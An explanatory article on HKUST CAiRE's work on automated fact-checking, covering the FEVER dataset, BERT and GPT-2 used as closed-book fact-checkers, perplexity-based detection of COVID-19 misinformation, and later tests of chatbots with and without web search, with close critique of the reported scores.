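# HKUST CAiRE's research on misinformation and language models as fact-checkers

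## What is automated fact-checking, and who worked on it at HKUST?

Automated fact-checking is the use of computer programs to judge whether claims are true. Most of these programs work much as a journalist would, by searching a trusted source for evidence and comparing the claim with what they find. Between 2018 and 2023, researchers at the Center for Artificial Intelligence Research (CAiRE) of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), led by the computer scientist Pascale Fung, worked on this standard method. They also worked on a more unusual one, in which a language model, the kind of program that underlies ChatGPT, judges the claim without looking anything up. Language models are notorious for producing falsehoods themselves, and the group's later papers also addressed that problem.

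### From a claim to a verdict

Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) illustrate the task in *FEVER* with the claim that the Rodney King riots happened in the most populous county in the USA. Researchers mostly split checking such a claim into three steps, which *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020) lists as document retrieval, sentence retrieval and claim verification.

Document retrieval is a search for pages that might be relevant to the claim. Here the program needs two Wikipedia pages, one on the 1992 Los Angeles riots and one on Los Angeles County, although the claim never mentions Los Angeles. In the second step, the program selects the relevant sentences from those pages. One sentence gives the riots' other name and places them in Los Angeles County, and another describes the county as the most populous in the country. The program needs both to check the claim. In the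 last step, an entailment model, which is a classifier that judges whether one sentence follows from another, takes the claim and the two sentences and returns a verdict, in this case "supported".

The search is hard because a claim can leave out the most useful search terms. Thorne and colleagues give the example of a claim that Fiji's largest island is Kauai. The sentence that refutes it describes Kauai as the oldest Hawaiian island and does not mention Fiji.

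Thorne and colleagues kept their own program simple. It used TF-IDF, a measure of word overlap that gives more weight to rare words, to choose the five best pages and then the five best sentences. A decomposable attention model then labelled the claim. This small neural network matches words in the claim with related words in the evidence, compares the matched pairs and combines the results. For claims that needed evidence, the five pages contained all of it 55.30% of the time, and the five sentences did so 44.22% of the time. When given the correct sentences, the attention model labelled 80.82% of claims correctly. When the program had to find its own evidence, it labelled 50.91% of test-set claims correctly, or 31.87% if a correct label counted only when the right evidence came with it.

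Most of the errors came from the search. In a sample of 961 faulty answers, the program had found no correct evidence in 58.27% of cases, while the entailment step had misjudged good evidence in only 13.84%. This could be a reason to try fact-checking without a search.

### The FEVER dataset

The claim about the riots comes from FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification), a dataset that much of this research relies on. Annotators made up all 185,445 of its claims. Thorne and colleagues gave them sentences from the opening sections of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages and asked them to write claims that each contained a single fact. To keep the claims from being paraphrases, the researchers also supplied the first sentences of any linked pages. For instance, an annotator who read that India borders China could combine this with the entry on China and write that India shares a border with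 the world's most populous country.

The annotators then altered their claims in up to six ways. The guidelines show what this does to the claim that Barack Obama toured the UK:

| Alteration | Resulting claim |
|---|---|
| Rephrase | Obama visited some places in the United Kingdom |
| Negate | Obama has never been to the UK |
| Substitute something similar | Obama visited France |
| Substitute something dissimilar | Obama attended the White House Correspondents' Dinner |
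| Make more specific | Obama made a state visit to London |
| Make more general | Obama visited a country in the EU |

The type of alteration does not determine whether the resulting claim is true; Obama did visit France, for example. Annotators therefore labelled the claims in a separate step, knowing which page each claim came from but not which sentence. They marked each claim as supported, refuted or "not enough information" (NEI), and for the first two labels they recorded the sentences that justified the choice.

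The NEI label covers claims that Wikipedia neither supports nor refutes, and the annotators applied it cautiously. A sentence that calls Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute the claim that she is Canadian, since a person can hold two citizenships. Thorne and colleagues wanted that claim labelled NEI unless there was more explicit evidence, though many readers would call it false. The label also complicates training, because an entailment model needs evidence to compare with the claim, and NEI claims have none. Thorne and colleagues therefore paired each NEI claim with a sentence from the Wikipedia page that best matched the claim. When they tried random Wikipedia sentences instead, the attention model scored higher when tested alone (88.00%) but worse in the full program, where it mistook related but uninformative sentences for proof or disproof.

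The labels seem fairly reliable. Five people labelled each of 7,506 claims, and their agreement was 0.68 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Thorne and colleagues also checked 227 examples themselves and found four with the wrong label. The recorded evidence is less complete. Ordinary annotators, advised to spend two or three minutes on a claim, found 72.36% of the evidence that expert annotators found without a time limit. A program could therefore lose marks for citing a valid sentence that nobody had recorded. To address this, the organisers of a 2018 competition on the dataset annotated new evidence that the competing programs found and added it to the test set, as described in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018).

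A program must search many more pages than the claims were based on: around 5.4 million Wikipedia documents, according to Lee, Li and colleagues (2020) in *Language Models as Fact Checkers?* Thorne and colleagues avoided the labels "true" and "false" because Wikipedia is only one source among many. A program that does well on FEVER agrees with Wikipedia as it stood in June 2017.

Earlier researchers had used real claims instead of inventing them. One dataset took 106 from fact-checking websites, and another took 12,800 from the American site PolitiFact. But a program could not read the journalists' evidence in either case, so somebody would have had to collect it again by hand. *FEVEROUS*, the paper on a later dataset that adds tables to the text, presents artificial claims as a way to avoid that work.

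FEVER's claims are not much like rumours. They average 9.4 words, counting punctuation marks as words, and each concerns one named subject. The guidelines also ruled out cautious phrases such as "it is reported that", which are common in rumours. About 87% of the claims need only one Wikipedia page, according to earlier work cited in *CFEVER* (2024), the paper on a Chinese counterpart. *CFEVER* contrasts this with real misinformation, where the relevant facts may be spread across several articles. The choice of subjects matters at least as much, because the annotators agreed, in a supplement to the guidelines, to flag anything about death, recent large-scale disasters or controversial religious and social questions. A rumour about COVID-19 could easily involve all of these. It might also concern an event so recent that no trusted source has written about it yet. A good score on FEVER is therefore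 weak evidence that a program could check rumours during a pandemic.

### Two kinds of language model

A language model is a program that estimates how probable a word is in a given context. During training, it predicts missing words in a very large collection of text, and after each attempt an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual word slightly more probable. A model that gives "Paris" a high probability after "the capital of France is" has, in some useful sense, stored a fact, even though nobody entered it. Closed-book checking relies on such stored facts, because the model judges a claim using only what it learned in training, without retrieving documents.

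The work in Hong Kong used two kinds of language model. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is a masked language model, trained to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, predicts the next word from the preceding words alone. To predict "populous" in the claim "The Rodney King riots happened in the most populous county in the USA", BERT can use the rest of the sentence, while GPT-2 can use only the words up to "most".

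That looks like a handicap, but it makes the probability of a whole sentence easy to compute. One multiplies the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

BERT's word probabilities can't simply be multiplied in this way, because each of its predictions already depends on later words. BERT is the natural choice for filling a blank in a claim, and GPT-2 for measuring how improbable the whole claim is under the model (its perplexity, once averaged per word). Neither measures truth, because both models will assign a high probability to a falsehood that people repeat often enough.

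### How to score a fact-checker

Accuracy, the share of claims that a program labels correctly, can be very misleading when one label is much more common than the others. If 80 of 100 claims are false, a program that always answers "false" is 80% accurate without reading any of them. The score from always giving the most common label is called the majority baseline, and a program has to beat it to show that it can check claims.

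The trick is visible in measures that treat each label separately. For the label "false", precision is the share of claims the program labels "false" that are false, and recall is the share of false claims that it labels "false". F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low. The constant program has a precision of 0.80, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.89 for "false". For "true", its recall is 0 and its F1 is 0 by convention. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the labels' F1 scores, here 0.44, so rare labels count as much as common ones.

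A second program correctly labels 15 of the 20 true claims but mislabels 15 of the 80 false ones as true, so it also gets 80 of the 100 claims right.

| | Always "false" | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| F1 for false claims | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| F1 for true claims | 0 | 0.60 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.73 |

Only the second program is useful, but a reader can't tell the two apart by accuracy alone. This is less of a problem on FEVER, because its test set has equal numbers of all three labels, so a program that always gives the same answer scores 33%. (In the training set, 55% of claims are supported.) It matters more whether a FEVER score requires correct evidence or only the correct label. The simple program described above scored 31.87% when correct evidence was required and 50.91% when only the label counted.

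### The researchers and their papers

CAiRE brings together staff and students from all four of HKUST's schools, according to its entry on the site of the Montreal Declaration, a statement of principles for responsible AI. Fung directed CAiRE from 2018 to 2024, according to her own website. The department page at HKUST and CAiRE's *Leadership* page still list her as director, but they are probably out of date. She remains a chair professor at HKUST and is co-founder and Chief Research and Innovation Officer of AMI Labs, a company that develops AI models of the physical world. The World Economic Forum's *Pascale Fung* page lists both posts, and AMI Labs lists her as part of its team. Before AMI Labs, she was a senior director at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory.

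Nayeon Lee, the first author of most of the fact-checking papers, earned a doctorate under Fung. Lee joined the chipmaker NVIDIA as a research scientist in August 2023, according to Lee's website, which was last updated that October, and may have moved since. Yejin Bang, a co-author on several of the papers, completed a doctoral thesis at HKUST, *Can I trust AI?* (2025), with Fung as one of two supervisors. Bang's website still describes Bang as a doctoral candidate looking for a job, but *Action100M* (Chen, Kasarla and colleagues, 2026), a newer paper on a video dataset, lists Bang at Meta's FAIR.

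In the group's first paper on fact-checking, *Improving Large-Scale Fact-Checking using Decomposable Attention Models and Lexical Tagging*, Lee, Chien-Sheng Wu and Fung (2018) worked on the search for evidence, the weak point of the standard method. They kept the sequence of steps but chose sentences with a decomposable attention model, trained to rank them by relevance to the claim, instead of by counting overlapping words. They also added lexical tagging, which labels words by features such as part of speech, so that the program can learn patterns that hold beyond the particular words in its training data. They reported a 38.80% improvement in the F1 of the retrieved evidence over a TF-IDF method, and a 65-fold increase in speed.

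That is a real gain, but from a low baseline. The evidence found by Thorne and colleagues' program had an F1 of just 17.47%. Its precision was only 10.79%, because the program always returned five sentences, when one is often enough.

The 2020 paper *Language Models as Fact Checkers?* has also become associated with the group, but it is a Facebook AI paper. Lee, a doctoral student of Fung's, is the first author and gives HKUST as affiliation, with a footnote stating that the work took place "while at Facebook AI". The five other authors, Belinda Li, Sinong Wang, Wen-tau Yih, Hao Ma and Madian Khabsa, all worked at Facebook AI. Fung is not an author. The paper belongs to the Hong Kong group's history mainly because Lee carried the idea into later papers that Fung co-authored.

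The main papers on the subject by members of the group are:

- 2018: Lee, Wu and Fung, *Improving Large-Scale Fact-Checking using Decomposable Attention Models and Lexical Tagging*
- 2020: Lee and colleagues, *Language Models as Fact Checkers?* (with Facebook AI, without Fung)
- 2020: Lee, Bang, Madotto and Fung, *Misinformation Has High Perplexity*
- 2021: Lee, Bang and colleagues, *Towards Few-Shot Fact-Checking via Perplexity*
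- 2021: Lee and colleagues, *On Unifying Misinformation Detection*
- 2022: Lee and colleagues, *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*
- 2023: Bang and colleagues, *A Multitask, Multilingual, Multimodal Evaluation of ChatGPT on Reasoning, Hallucination, and Interactivity*
- 2025: Bang, Ji and colleagues, *HalluLens*, a test for hallucination, the production of text that is false or unsupported by its source

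## Can a language model check a claim from memory alone?

In *Language Models as Fact Checkers?*, Lee and colleagues dropped the search for evidence, which had caused most of the first FEVER program's errors. Google had trained BERT on Wikipedia and other text, so the team asked whether the model could supply the evidence itself. Such a fact-checker would need no collection of documents and would skip a slow step. It might also improve as language models improved.

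They borrowed the technique from earlier work on question answering, which turned a question such as "Where is Microsoft's headquarters?" into a sentence with a blank at the end and had a language model fill it in. A claim is easier to treat this way because it is already a sentence.

### Two pilot experiments

In the first pilot, two people who knew FEVER well checked 50 randomly chosen claims using only BERT's predictions for hidden words. One claim was that Thomas Jefferson founded the University of Virginia after retiring. A participant could hide "Virginia" to check which university Jefferson founded, or hide "Thomas Jefferson" to check who founded it. If BERT's top prediction matched the hidden word, the claim counted as supported, and otherwise as refuted. BERT predicted "Virginia", so this claim counted as supported.

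The participants were right 55% of the time on average. This is very weak evidence, though Lee and colleagues found it encouraging. In the training set, 55% of claims were supported. If the same was true of the 50 claims tested, answering "supported" every time would have worked just as well. With only 50 claims, the margin of error is also roughly 14 percentage points either way.

The second pilot covered all of FEVER and needed no human judgement. The researchers always hid the last word, skipped claims if that word was not in BERT's vocabulary, and applied the same matching rule. For the label "supported", precision was 56% and F1 was 59%, which implies a recall of about 62%.

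Here too, it is useful to compare BERT with a program that gives every claim the same answer. Suntwal, Paul and colleagues (2019), in *On the Importance of Delexicalization for Fact Verification*, count 86,701 supported claims among the 165,447 in FEVER's training and development sets, or 52%. A program that called every claim supported would have a precision of 52% and an F1 of 69%. BERT's guesses were about four points better on precision and about ten points worse on F1, though the skipped claims could shift these figures somewhat. The guesses may reflect a little knowledge, but the pilots hardly support their paper's conclusion that the approach is feasible.

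### How the full method works

The full method automates both human steps. An off-the-shelf program finds the named entities in the claim, such as people, places and dates, and hides the last one. Lee and colleagues chose named entities because hiding a word like "the" would test BERT's grammar rather than its factual knowledge. Suppose the hidden word in the Jefferson claim is again "Virginia". BERT-Large, a 24-layer version of the model, fills the blank with the word it gives the highest probability, and the completed sentence becomes the "evidence".

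An entailment model then compares this sentence with the claim. This is meant to fix a weakness of the pilots, which counted a synonym of the hidden word as a mismatch. The researchers took the 400 numbers that the entailment model computes just before its verdict and fed those, rather than the verdict itself, into a small neural network they had trained on FEVER to choose between supported, refuted and NEI.

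What BERT produces here hardly counts as evidence, because it is the claim itself with at most one name changed. If BERT restores "Virginia", the two sentences are identical, and the method has not tested whether Jefferson founded the university or did so after retiring. If the claim said that Jefferson refused to found the University of Virginia, BERT might well fill the blank in the same way. The method also gives readers nothing to look up. For these reasons, Lee and colleagues scored only the labels, not the evidence.

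### The results

For comparison, the researchers trained two classifiers that use BERT to read the claim without filling in a blank. In the "frozen" version, they trained only a small network on top of BERT. In the "fine-tuned" version, they also trained BERT's weights.

| Method | Retrieves evidence? | Accuracy on FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Same label every time | No | 33% |
| Frozen BERT | No | 38% |
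| FEVER baseline | Yes | 48.8% |
| BERT filling in blanks | No | 49% |
| Fine-tuned BERT | No | 57% |
| Best system in the 2018 competition | Yes | 68% |
| Best system in 2020 (DREAM) | Yes | 77% |

The main result is that filling in blanks nearly tied with the FEVER baseline, a simple retrieval program by Thorne and colleagues. Their own figure of 50.91% would put the baseline slightly ahead. Either way, the baseline is weak, and the best retrieval systems of the time scored 20 to 30 points higher.

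The paper also states that filling in blanks beats the frozen classifier on all metrics. That is true of the averages, including macro-F1 (0.44 against 0.33), but not of the individual labels:

| Label | Filling in blanks: precision / recall / F1 | Frozen BERT: precision / recall / F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 0.41 / 0.92 / 0.57 | 0.43 / 0.09 / 0.15 |
| Refuted | 0.76 / 0.38 / 0.51 | 0.36 / 0.69 / 0.47 |
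| NEI | 0.58 / 0.15 / 0.24 | 0.39 / 0.35 / 0.37 |

The frozen classifier has a higher F1 than the other method on "not enough information" (NEI) claims, and it identifies 69% of refuted claims, compared with 38%. It still performs poorly, because it gets that result by labeling nearly two thirds of all claims as refuted.

Filling in blanks errs in the opposite direction. A third of the test claims are supported, and the method finds 92% of them, so its correct "supported" verdicts make up 0.92 × 1/3, or about 31%, of all claims. Only 41% of its "supported" verdicts are correct. The share of claims that it calls supported is therefore

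0.92 × 1/3 ÷ 0.41 ≈ 0.75

The same calculation gives 17% for refuted and 9% for NEI. A fact-checker that labels three quarters of claims as supported, when only a third are, would filter misinformation poorly. The training set contains disproportionately many supported claims, which may partly explain the result.

These figures also cast doubt on Lee and colleagues' conclusion that the method cannot tell refuted claims from NEI claims. Its main trouble is telling either group from true claims. The method rarely calls a claim refuted, and when it does, it is right 76% of the time. Its wrong "refuted" verdicts amount to only about 4% of all claims, too few to account for the NEI claims it misses. It must have labeled at least seven in ten NEI claims and at least half of the refuted ones as supported.

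### Why BERT fills the blank wrongly

Some of BERT's guesses look like knowledge. It correctly completed the claims that Kuching is the capital of Sarawak and that the director of *The Beach* was Danny Boyle, although it only had to fill in the surname in the second.

In one error, BERT completed "Tim Roth was born in" with "London", while the claim had "1961". Both are correct, but Wikipedia articles usually give a birth date in brackets after the name and use "was born in" for the place, and BERT had learned that pattern. It named a city or country for every test claim of this form. Lee and colleagues suggest that "Tim Roth (born" followed by a blank would have produced the year, so BERT may well have stored the fact even though the claim's wording did not prompt BERT to produce it.

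Other blanks had several good answers. For "Chile is a", BERT offered "democracy" where the claim had "country". About 1,100 test claims had fewer than five words or punctuation marks, which gave BERT very little context. One was "Seohyun sings", about a South Korean singer. With the verb hidden, BERT guessed "Park".

The pilots' matching rule would count each of these true claims as refuted. A mismatch between BERT's guess and the claim can mean that the claim is false, that BERT never stored the fact, or that the blank allowed several answers. The method cannot reliably tell these cases apart, although its final classifier can learn to give less weight to a mismatch.

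### How much of the score is knowledge?

A program can also do well on FEVER without knowing anything about the subjects of the claims. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019), Schuster, Shah and colleagues trained BERT to label FEVER claims with no evidence. It labeled 61.7% of the development set correctly, compared with 33.3% for the majority baseline.

Some of BERT's success could come from knowledge it gained by training on Wikipedia. To find out how much, the researchers trained a simpler classifier twice. One version started with word vectors learned from a large body of text, which carry some information about the world, and scored 57.3%. The other started with random vectors and scored 54.1%. The second version had no information about the world before training, so most of its success must come from patterns in the training claims.

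In the training set, 83% of the occurrences of "did not" and 90% of those of "yet to" were in refuted claims. Schuster and colleagues trace this to how annotators altered the claims. Other patterns involve the subject of the claim. Suntwal and colleagues found that 31 of the 34 statements containing "American Author" had the same label.

*Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) has a similar result for RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT. Given only the claim, RoBERTa labelled 61.5% of validation claims correctly, or 79.1% with the "not enough info" (NEI) claims removed.

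Fine-tuned BERT is itself a claim-only classifier, so its 57% in the 2020 results doesn't measure what BERT remembers. It may score higher than filling in blanks only because it learned more about how FEVER's annotators wrote. Filling in blanks scores 49%, about five points below the classifier that started from random vectors. That gap is only approximate, because the scores come from different parts of FEVER and the classifiers differ in design. Still, filling in blanks does no better than a classifier that relies on giveaway phrases, so its score doesn't establish that it uses stored facts.

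For the same reason, the tie with the FEVER baseline is only weak support for Lee and colleagues' inference that language models are at least as effective a source of knowledge as standard baselines. Both programs learned from FEVER's labels, and both score lower than a program can by using only the claims' wording. Even the last stage of the fill-in method could learn from wording, because the entailment model's numbers depend on the claim as well as on BERT's guess. Only the pilots avoid this problem, because they involved no training on the labels, and their results were hardly better than giving the same answer every time.

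Programs that are given evidence also rely on the wording of claims. Schuster and colleagues wrote new pairs of claims and evidence in which every claim appeared once with supporting evidence and once with refuting evidence, so wording alone was no help and guessing would score 50%. A leading system from the 2018 competition fell from 81.8% on ordinary supported and refuted claims to 58.7% on the new pairs, and a BERT classifier fell from 86.2% to 58.3%. Giving more weight to training examples that break the usual patterns raised BERT's score on the new pairs to only 61.6%. The 68% and 77% in the table above therefore probably overstate how well those programs check claims, too.

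Evidence still helps on FEVER. RoBERTa scored 61.5% from the claim alone and 88.9% when it also received an evidence sentence. This 27-point gap is a better guide to the value of evidence than the tie in the 2020 paper.

### From BERT to ChatGPT

Later models made the blank unnecessary because a user could ask whether a claim was true. Soon after ChatGPT's release, the Hong Kong group tested it on 23 datasets in *A Multitask, Multilingual, Multimodal Evaluation of ChatGPT on Reasoning, Hallucination, and Interactivity* (Bang, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2023). Pelucchi notes in a student thesis that the tasks included misinformation detection.

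The ChatGPT of early 2023 had no external source to consult, so this was closed-book checking again. Bang and colleagues link that limitation to errors in which the model adds statements from memory that cannot be verified from its source text. They also found that ChatGPT was 63.41% accurate on average across ten categories of reasoning, and called it an unreliable reasoner. Both weaknesses matter because a fact-checker often has to recall two facts correctly and then combine them.

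### What search adds now

Many chatbots can now search the web, so researchers can compare the same model with and without search. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact journalists had already checked. The models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or answer that they lacked the information.

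Working from memory, standard models had a macro-F1 of only about 0.1 to 0.3. Models trained to reason at length before answering did little better. GPT-4o with web search reached a macro-F1 of 0.76 and an accuracy of 77%. Its macro-F1 rose to 0.92 when the researchers also supplied summaries of PolitiFact articles.

The low scores partly reflect the fine scale. A model that calls a "Mostly false" claim "False" gets no credit, and DeVerna and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-3 matched PolitiFact nearly 70% of the time when choosing only between true and false. The high scores need more caution because PolitiFact's verdicts were already on the web for a search to find, and each summary ended with the verdict. A score of 0.92 shows that a model can find and repeat a published judgement, but it is little evidence of how well the model would judge a new rumour that nobody has checked.

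*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested more recent models on 225 facts that had changed after the models' training, such as a footballer's club or a company's chief executive. Most claims came in two versions, one current and one outdated. As in the test by Schuster and colleagues, a claim's wording gives very little indication of whether it is true, and guessing yields about 50% accuracy.

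| Model | From memory | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, with OpenAI's own web search | 55.7% | 97.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, with fixed search results | 54.6% | 89.6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.6% | 93.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 51.0% | 93.1% |
| gemma-4-31b | 45.7% | 77.2% |
| qwen3-8b | 58.4% | 85.4% |

All the models below the first row received the same fixed search results. The percentages exclude claims that a model declined to judge, which happened more often without search. In the first row, Luna gave a verdict on 345 claims from memory and 443 with search.

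The scores in the middle column are near chance because the facts concern events that happened after the models were trained, so no model could remember them. The scores don't show how well a current model would check an old, settled fact like the founding of the University of Virginia. But they clearly show that better memory would not help a model check claims about events too recent for its training, which are the subject of many rumours.

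Search introduces its own errors. In August 2026, Luna was asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. It ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and replied that the claim was accurate, although Enrique Lores had taken over in March. Across the models with fixed search results, answers were outdated 6.4% of the time when the model relied on the short extracts in the results list, and 1.3% when it opened a page and cited it. *Look It Up* (2025), which tested models on questions instead of claims, found that a single precise search was often worthwhile, but repeated searches on fast-changing topics brought diminishing returns.

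Walters and colleagues also tested models on 50 false claims that a player still belonged to a former club, either having them search for evidence or putting the player's Wikipedia page in the prompt. The model gemma-4-31b accepted 14 of the claims when it had to search, without opening a single page, and none when it was given the page. The much smaller qwen3-8b accepted 16 of 49 when it had to search and 8 of 49 when it was given the page.

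## Does a language model find false claims more surprising?

The Hong Kong group's next method used the probability of every word in a claim, rather than testing one word by filling in a blank. *Misinformation Has High Perplexity* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2020) proposed that a language model trained on reliable evidence would assign lower probabilities to false claims than to true ones. If so, a program could flag misinformation about a new event such as COVID-19 before anyone had labelled thousands of claims to train a classifier.

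### How the score works

As a formula, the perplexity of a text of n words is

PPL = (1 / P(w₁, …, wₙ))^(1/n)

A perplexity of 14 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among 14 equally likely words.

In an example from the 2020 paper, a model continues the phrase "5G communication transmits". It gives "information" a probability of 0.7 and "COVID-19" a probability of 0.0002. Suppose, for simplicity, that each of the first three words has a probability of 0.5. The two sentences then score

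- "… information": (1 / (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7))^(1/4) ≈ 1.8
- "… COVID-19": (1 / (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.0002))^(1/4) ≈ 14.1

One word makes the second score almost eight times as high. The effect is much weaker in longer claims, because the score is an average over all the words. If the same two endings followed 19 words with a probability of 0.5 each, the perplexities would be about 2.0 and 3.0. A long claim with one false detail can therefore score about the same as the true version.

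To turn the score into a verdict, the program needs a threshold. It calls claims above the threshold false and the rest true.

### Two ways to supply the evidence

GPT-2 predates the pandemic, so the researchers had to give it evidence about COVID-19. In the 2020 version, a search picked the ten sentences most similar to each claim. A filter removed unreliable or useless ones, such as quotations from social media posts and statements by the person who made the claim, and kept the best three. Lee and colleagues pooled the sentences for all the claims and trained the smallest GPT-2 on them for five rounds. Training makes the wording of the evidence more probable, so claims that resemble the evidence get lower scores. A true claim that the virus spreads mainly through respiratory droplets scored 5.8, while "5G helps COVID-19 spread" scored 178.2.

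A year later, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2021) introduced a simpler method in *Towards Few-Shot Fact-Checking via Perplexity*. They put the evidence before the claim and computed the perplexity of only the claim's words, each given the evidence and the words before it. They left the model's weights unchanged and learned only the perplexity threshold, using 2, 10 or 50 labelled examples, hence "few-shot".

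The 2020 paper calls its method unsupervised, which is not quite accurate. GPT-2 was trained without labels, but the researchers used labelled claims from the test sets to choose the threshold, tuning it on some claims and testing on the others. They also tried six training lengths and reported the best result. The later paper's method needs some labels too, but that paper reports how many it uses.

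### The COVID-19 claims

The group built two sets of claims. The scientific set contains myths and facts about the virus from Medical News Today, the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In 2020 it had 142 claims, of which 101 were false. The 2021 paper's version had 172, with 30 more true claims and the same number of false ones. The evidence came from research articles. In 2021, the group's own search system, CAiRE-COVID, retrieved these articles.

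Some of the "false" claims were merely unverifiable at the time, such as the prediction that the virus would die off when temperatures rose in spring. The 2021 paper renames the labels "supported" and "unsupported", which fit these claims better. The labels also reflect what was known in March 2020, when it was true that no vaccine existed.

The other set consists of 340 claims that PolitiFact had checked, many of them political. The researchers counted PolitiFact's three lowest ratings as false and the three highest, including "half true", as true. That made 263 claims false and 77 true.

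PolitiFact's articles contain excerpts from sources and a paragraph in which the journalists justify their rating. Lee and colleagues used only the excerpts in 2020, to keep explicit verdicts out of the evidence, but in 2021 they used the justification as evidence. A program given that paragraph has less checking to do, because a journalist has already explained what is wrong with the claim.

### Compared with always answering "false"

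Both sets contain far more false claims than true ones, except that the enlarged scientific set is somewhat more balanced. The 2020 results therefore need a comparison with a program that calls everything false, which the paper does not make. The scores for that program follow from the sizes of the sets:

| | Accuracy | F1 for false claims | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific set: always "false" | 71.1% | 83.1% | 41.6% |
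| Scientific set: perplexity | 75.4% | 83.1% | 69.8% |
| PolitiFact set: always "false" | 77.4% | 87.2% | 43.6% |
| PolitiFact set: perplexity | 74.4% | 84.2% | 58.8% |

On the scientific set, perplexity scores four points higher on accuracy but no better on F1 for false claims. On the PolitiFact set, it scores worse on both measures.

The method beats the constant program on macro-F1, but that is easy to do because the constant program never recognises a true claim. A program that guessed at random, calling the right proportion of claims false, would score about 50%. The method beats that by about 20 points on the scientific set and 9 on the PolitiFact set. The reported scores also imply that it accepted only about half of the true scientific claims and a quarter of the true PolitiFact claims, and flagged the rest as false.

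Lee and colleagues also trained BERT classifiers on older PolitiFact claims. The classifiers needed about 500 labelled examples to beat perplexity on macro-F1, and the better one reached 67.7% with about 10,000. This supports the paper's main practical argument, that perplexity is useful when labels are scarce.

The 2021 paper does include a majority baseline. It also adds FEVER, with refuted and "not enough information" claims merged into one label and equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. The table gives accuracy and then macro-F1, with thresholds set on 50 examples:

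| | Scientific | PolitiFact | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label every time | 58.7% / 37.0% | 77.4% / 43.6% | 50.0% / 33.3% |
| GPT-2 base | 74.7% / 73.8% | 73.6% / 59.9% | 67.5% / 64.7% |
| GPT-2 XL | 78.2% / 77.6% | 72.8% / 59.9% | 73.7% / 71.7% |
| GPT-2 XL without evidence | 73.4% / 70.2% | 72.0% / 56.1% | 56.7% / 47.6% |

The scientific and FEVER results are clearly better than the baseline. Even with two examples, GPT-2 base was 66.8% accurate on the scientific set and 61.9% on FEVER, while fine-tuned classifiers did little better than chance. A threshold is a single number, so two examples can be enough to set it approximately.

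On the PolitiFact set, every GPT-2 model that Lee and colleagues tested was less accurate than the 77.4% majority baseline, regardless of its size or the number of examples. BERT reached 77.7% with two examples but fell below the baseline with more. Lee and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that their classifiers beat the majority baseline on all tasks in all settings. A larger model didn't help with political claims, although GPT-2 XL has about 13 times as many parameters as GPT-2 base.

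### How much does the evidence matter?

For the last row of the table, the researchers removed the evidence and scored the claim alone. Macro-F1 on FEVER fell from 71.7% to 47.6%, a drop of 24 points (the paper's text says about 15), so the score on that dataset depends mostly on the evidence.

On the scientific set, by contrast, GPT-2 XL labelled 73% of claims correctly without evidence, although it had not been trained on any text about COVID-19. General medical knowledge may explain part of this, since respiratory droplets and fever are also features of other diseases. Style probably explains another part. The true claims include standard public health advice, while the myths involve goose fat, mustard patches and helicopters spraying disinfectant, to which a model can assign a low probability without checking whether the claims are true.

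Removing the evidence on the PolitiFact set lowered accuracy by less than one point and macro-F1 by about four points. The method made so little use of the journalists' justifications that it matters little whether they gave away the answers. A justification that explains why a claim is false has to discuss the claim and often repeats its words, which can make the false claim more probable under the language model.

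In one example from the 2020 paper, the claim was that ibuprofen worsens COVID-19 symptoms, and the search found a statement that there was no current evidence for it. A human reader would take this as a reason to doubt the claim. But the statement contains nearly all of the claim's words, so training the model on it lowered the claim's perplexity, and the method labeled the claim true.

### Negation

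Lee and colleagues tested this weakness by adding a negated copy of every scientific claim, with the opposite label and the same evidence. For example, they paired "5G helps COVID-19 spread" with "5G does not help COVID-19 spread". With a threshold set on two examples, accuracy fell from 66.8% to 53.0%. This is barely above the 50% that guessing would score, since each pair contains one claim of each label.

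The paper reports, as reassurance, that perplexity differed by 122 on average between a claim and its negation. This average ignores which of the two scored higher, so it shows that the word "not" changes the score, but not that the false version gets the higher one. Some of the new labels are also doubtful. For example, if nobody knows whether the virus will die off in spring, evidence doesn't support the claim that it won't.

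In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) show why negation undermines perplexity as a test for false claims. They measured the correlation between the truth of simple statements and the probability that LLaMA-2-70B, a much larger model than GPT-2, gave them. The correlation was 0.85 for statements that a city is in a certain country and 0.95 for translations of Spanish words. Adding "not" changed the correlations to −0.63 and −0.89. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country. The association between "Paris" and "France" outweighs the "not", so low perplexity is a sign of falsehood in such sentences.

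Classifiers trained on FEVER have trouble with negation too. In *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification*, Thorne and Vlachos (2019) used simple rules to rewrite FEVER claims and tested the four best systems from the 2018 competition on them. Simple negations lowered the systems' accuracy by 15 to 26 points. The 2021 perplexity paper attributes a 29-point loss to negation, but that figure covers all the rewrites, including some that kept the meaning. With more examples, those classifiers could in principle learn what "not" does, but the perplexity method could not, because its only adjustable part is a threshold.

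### Unusual wording

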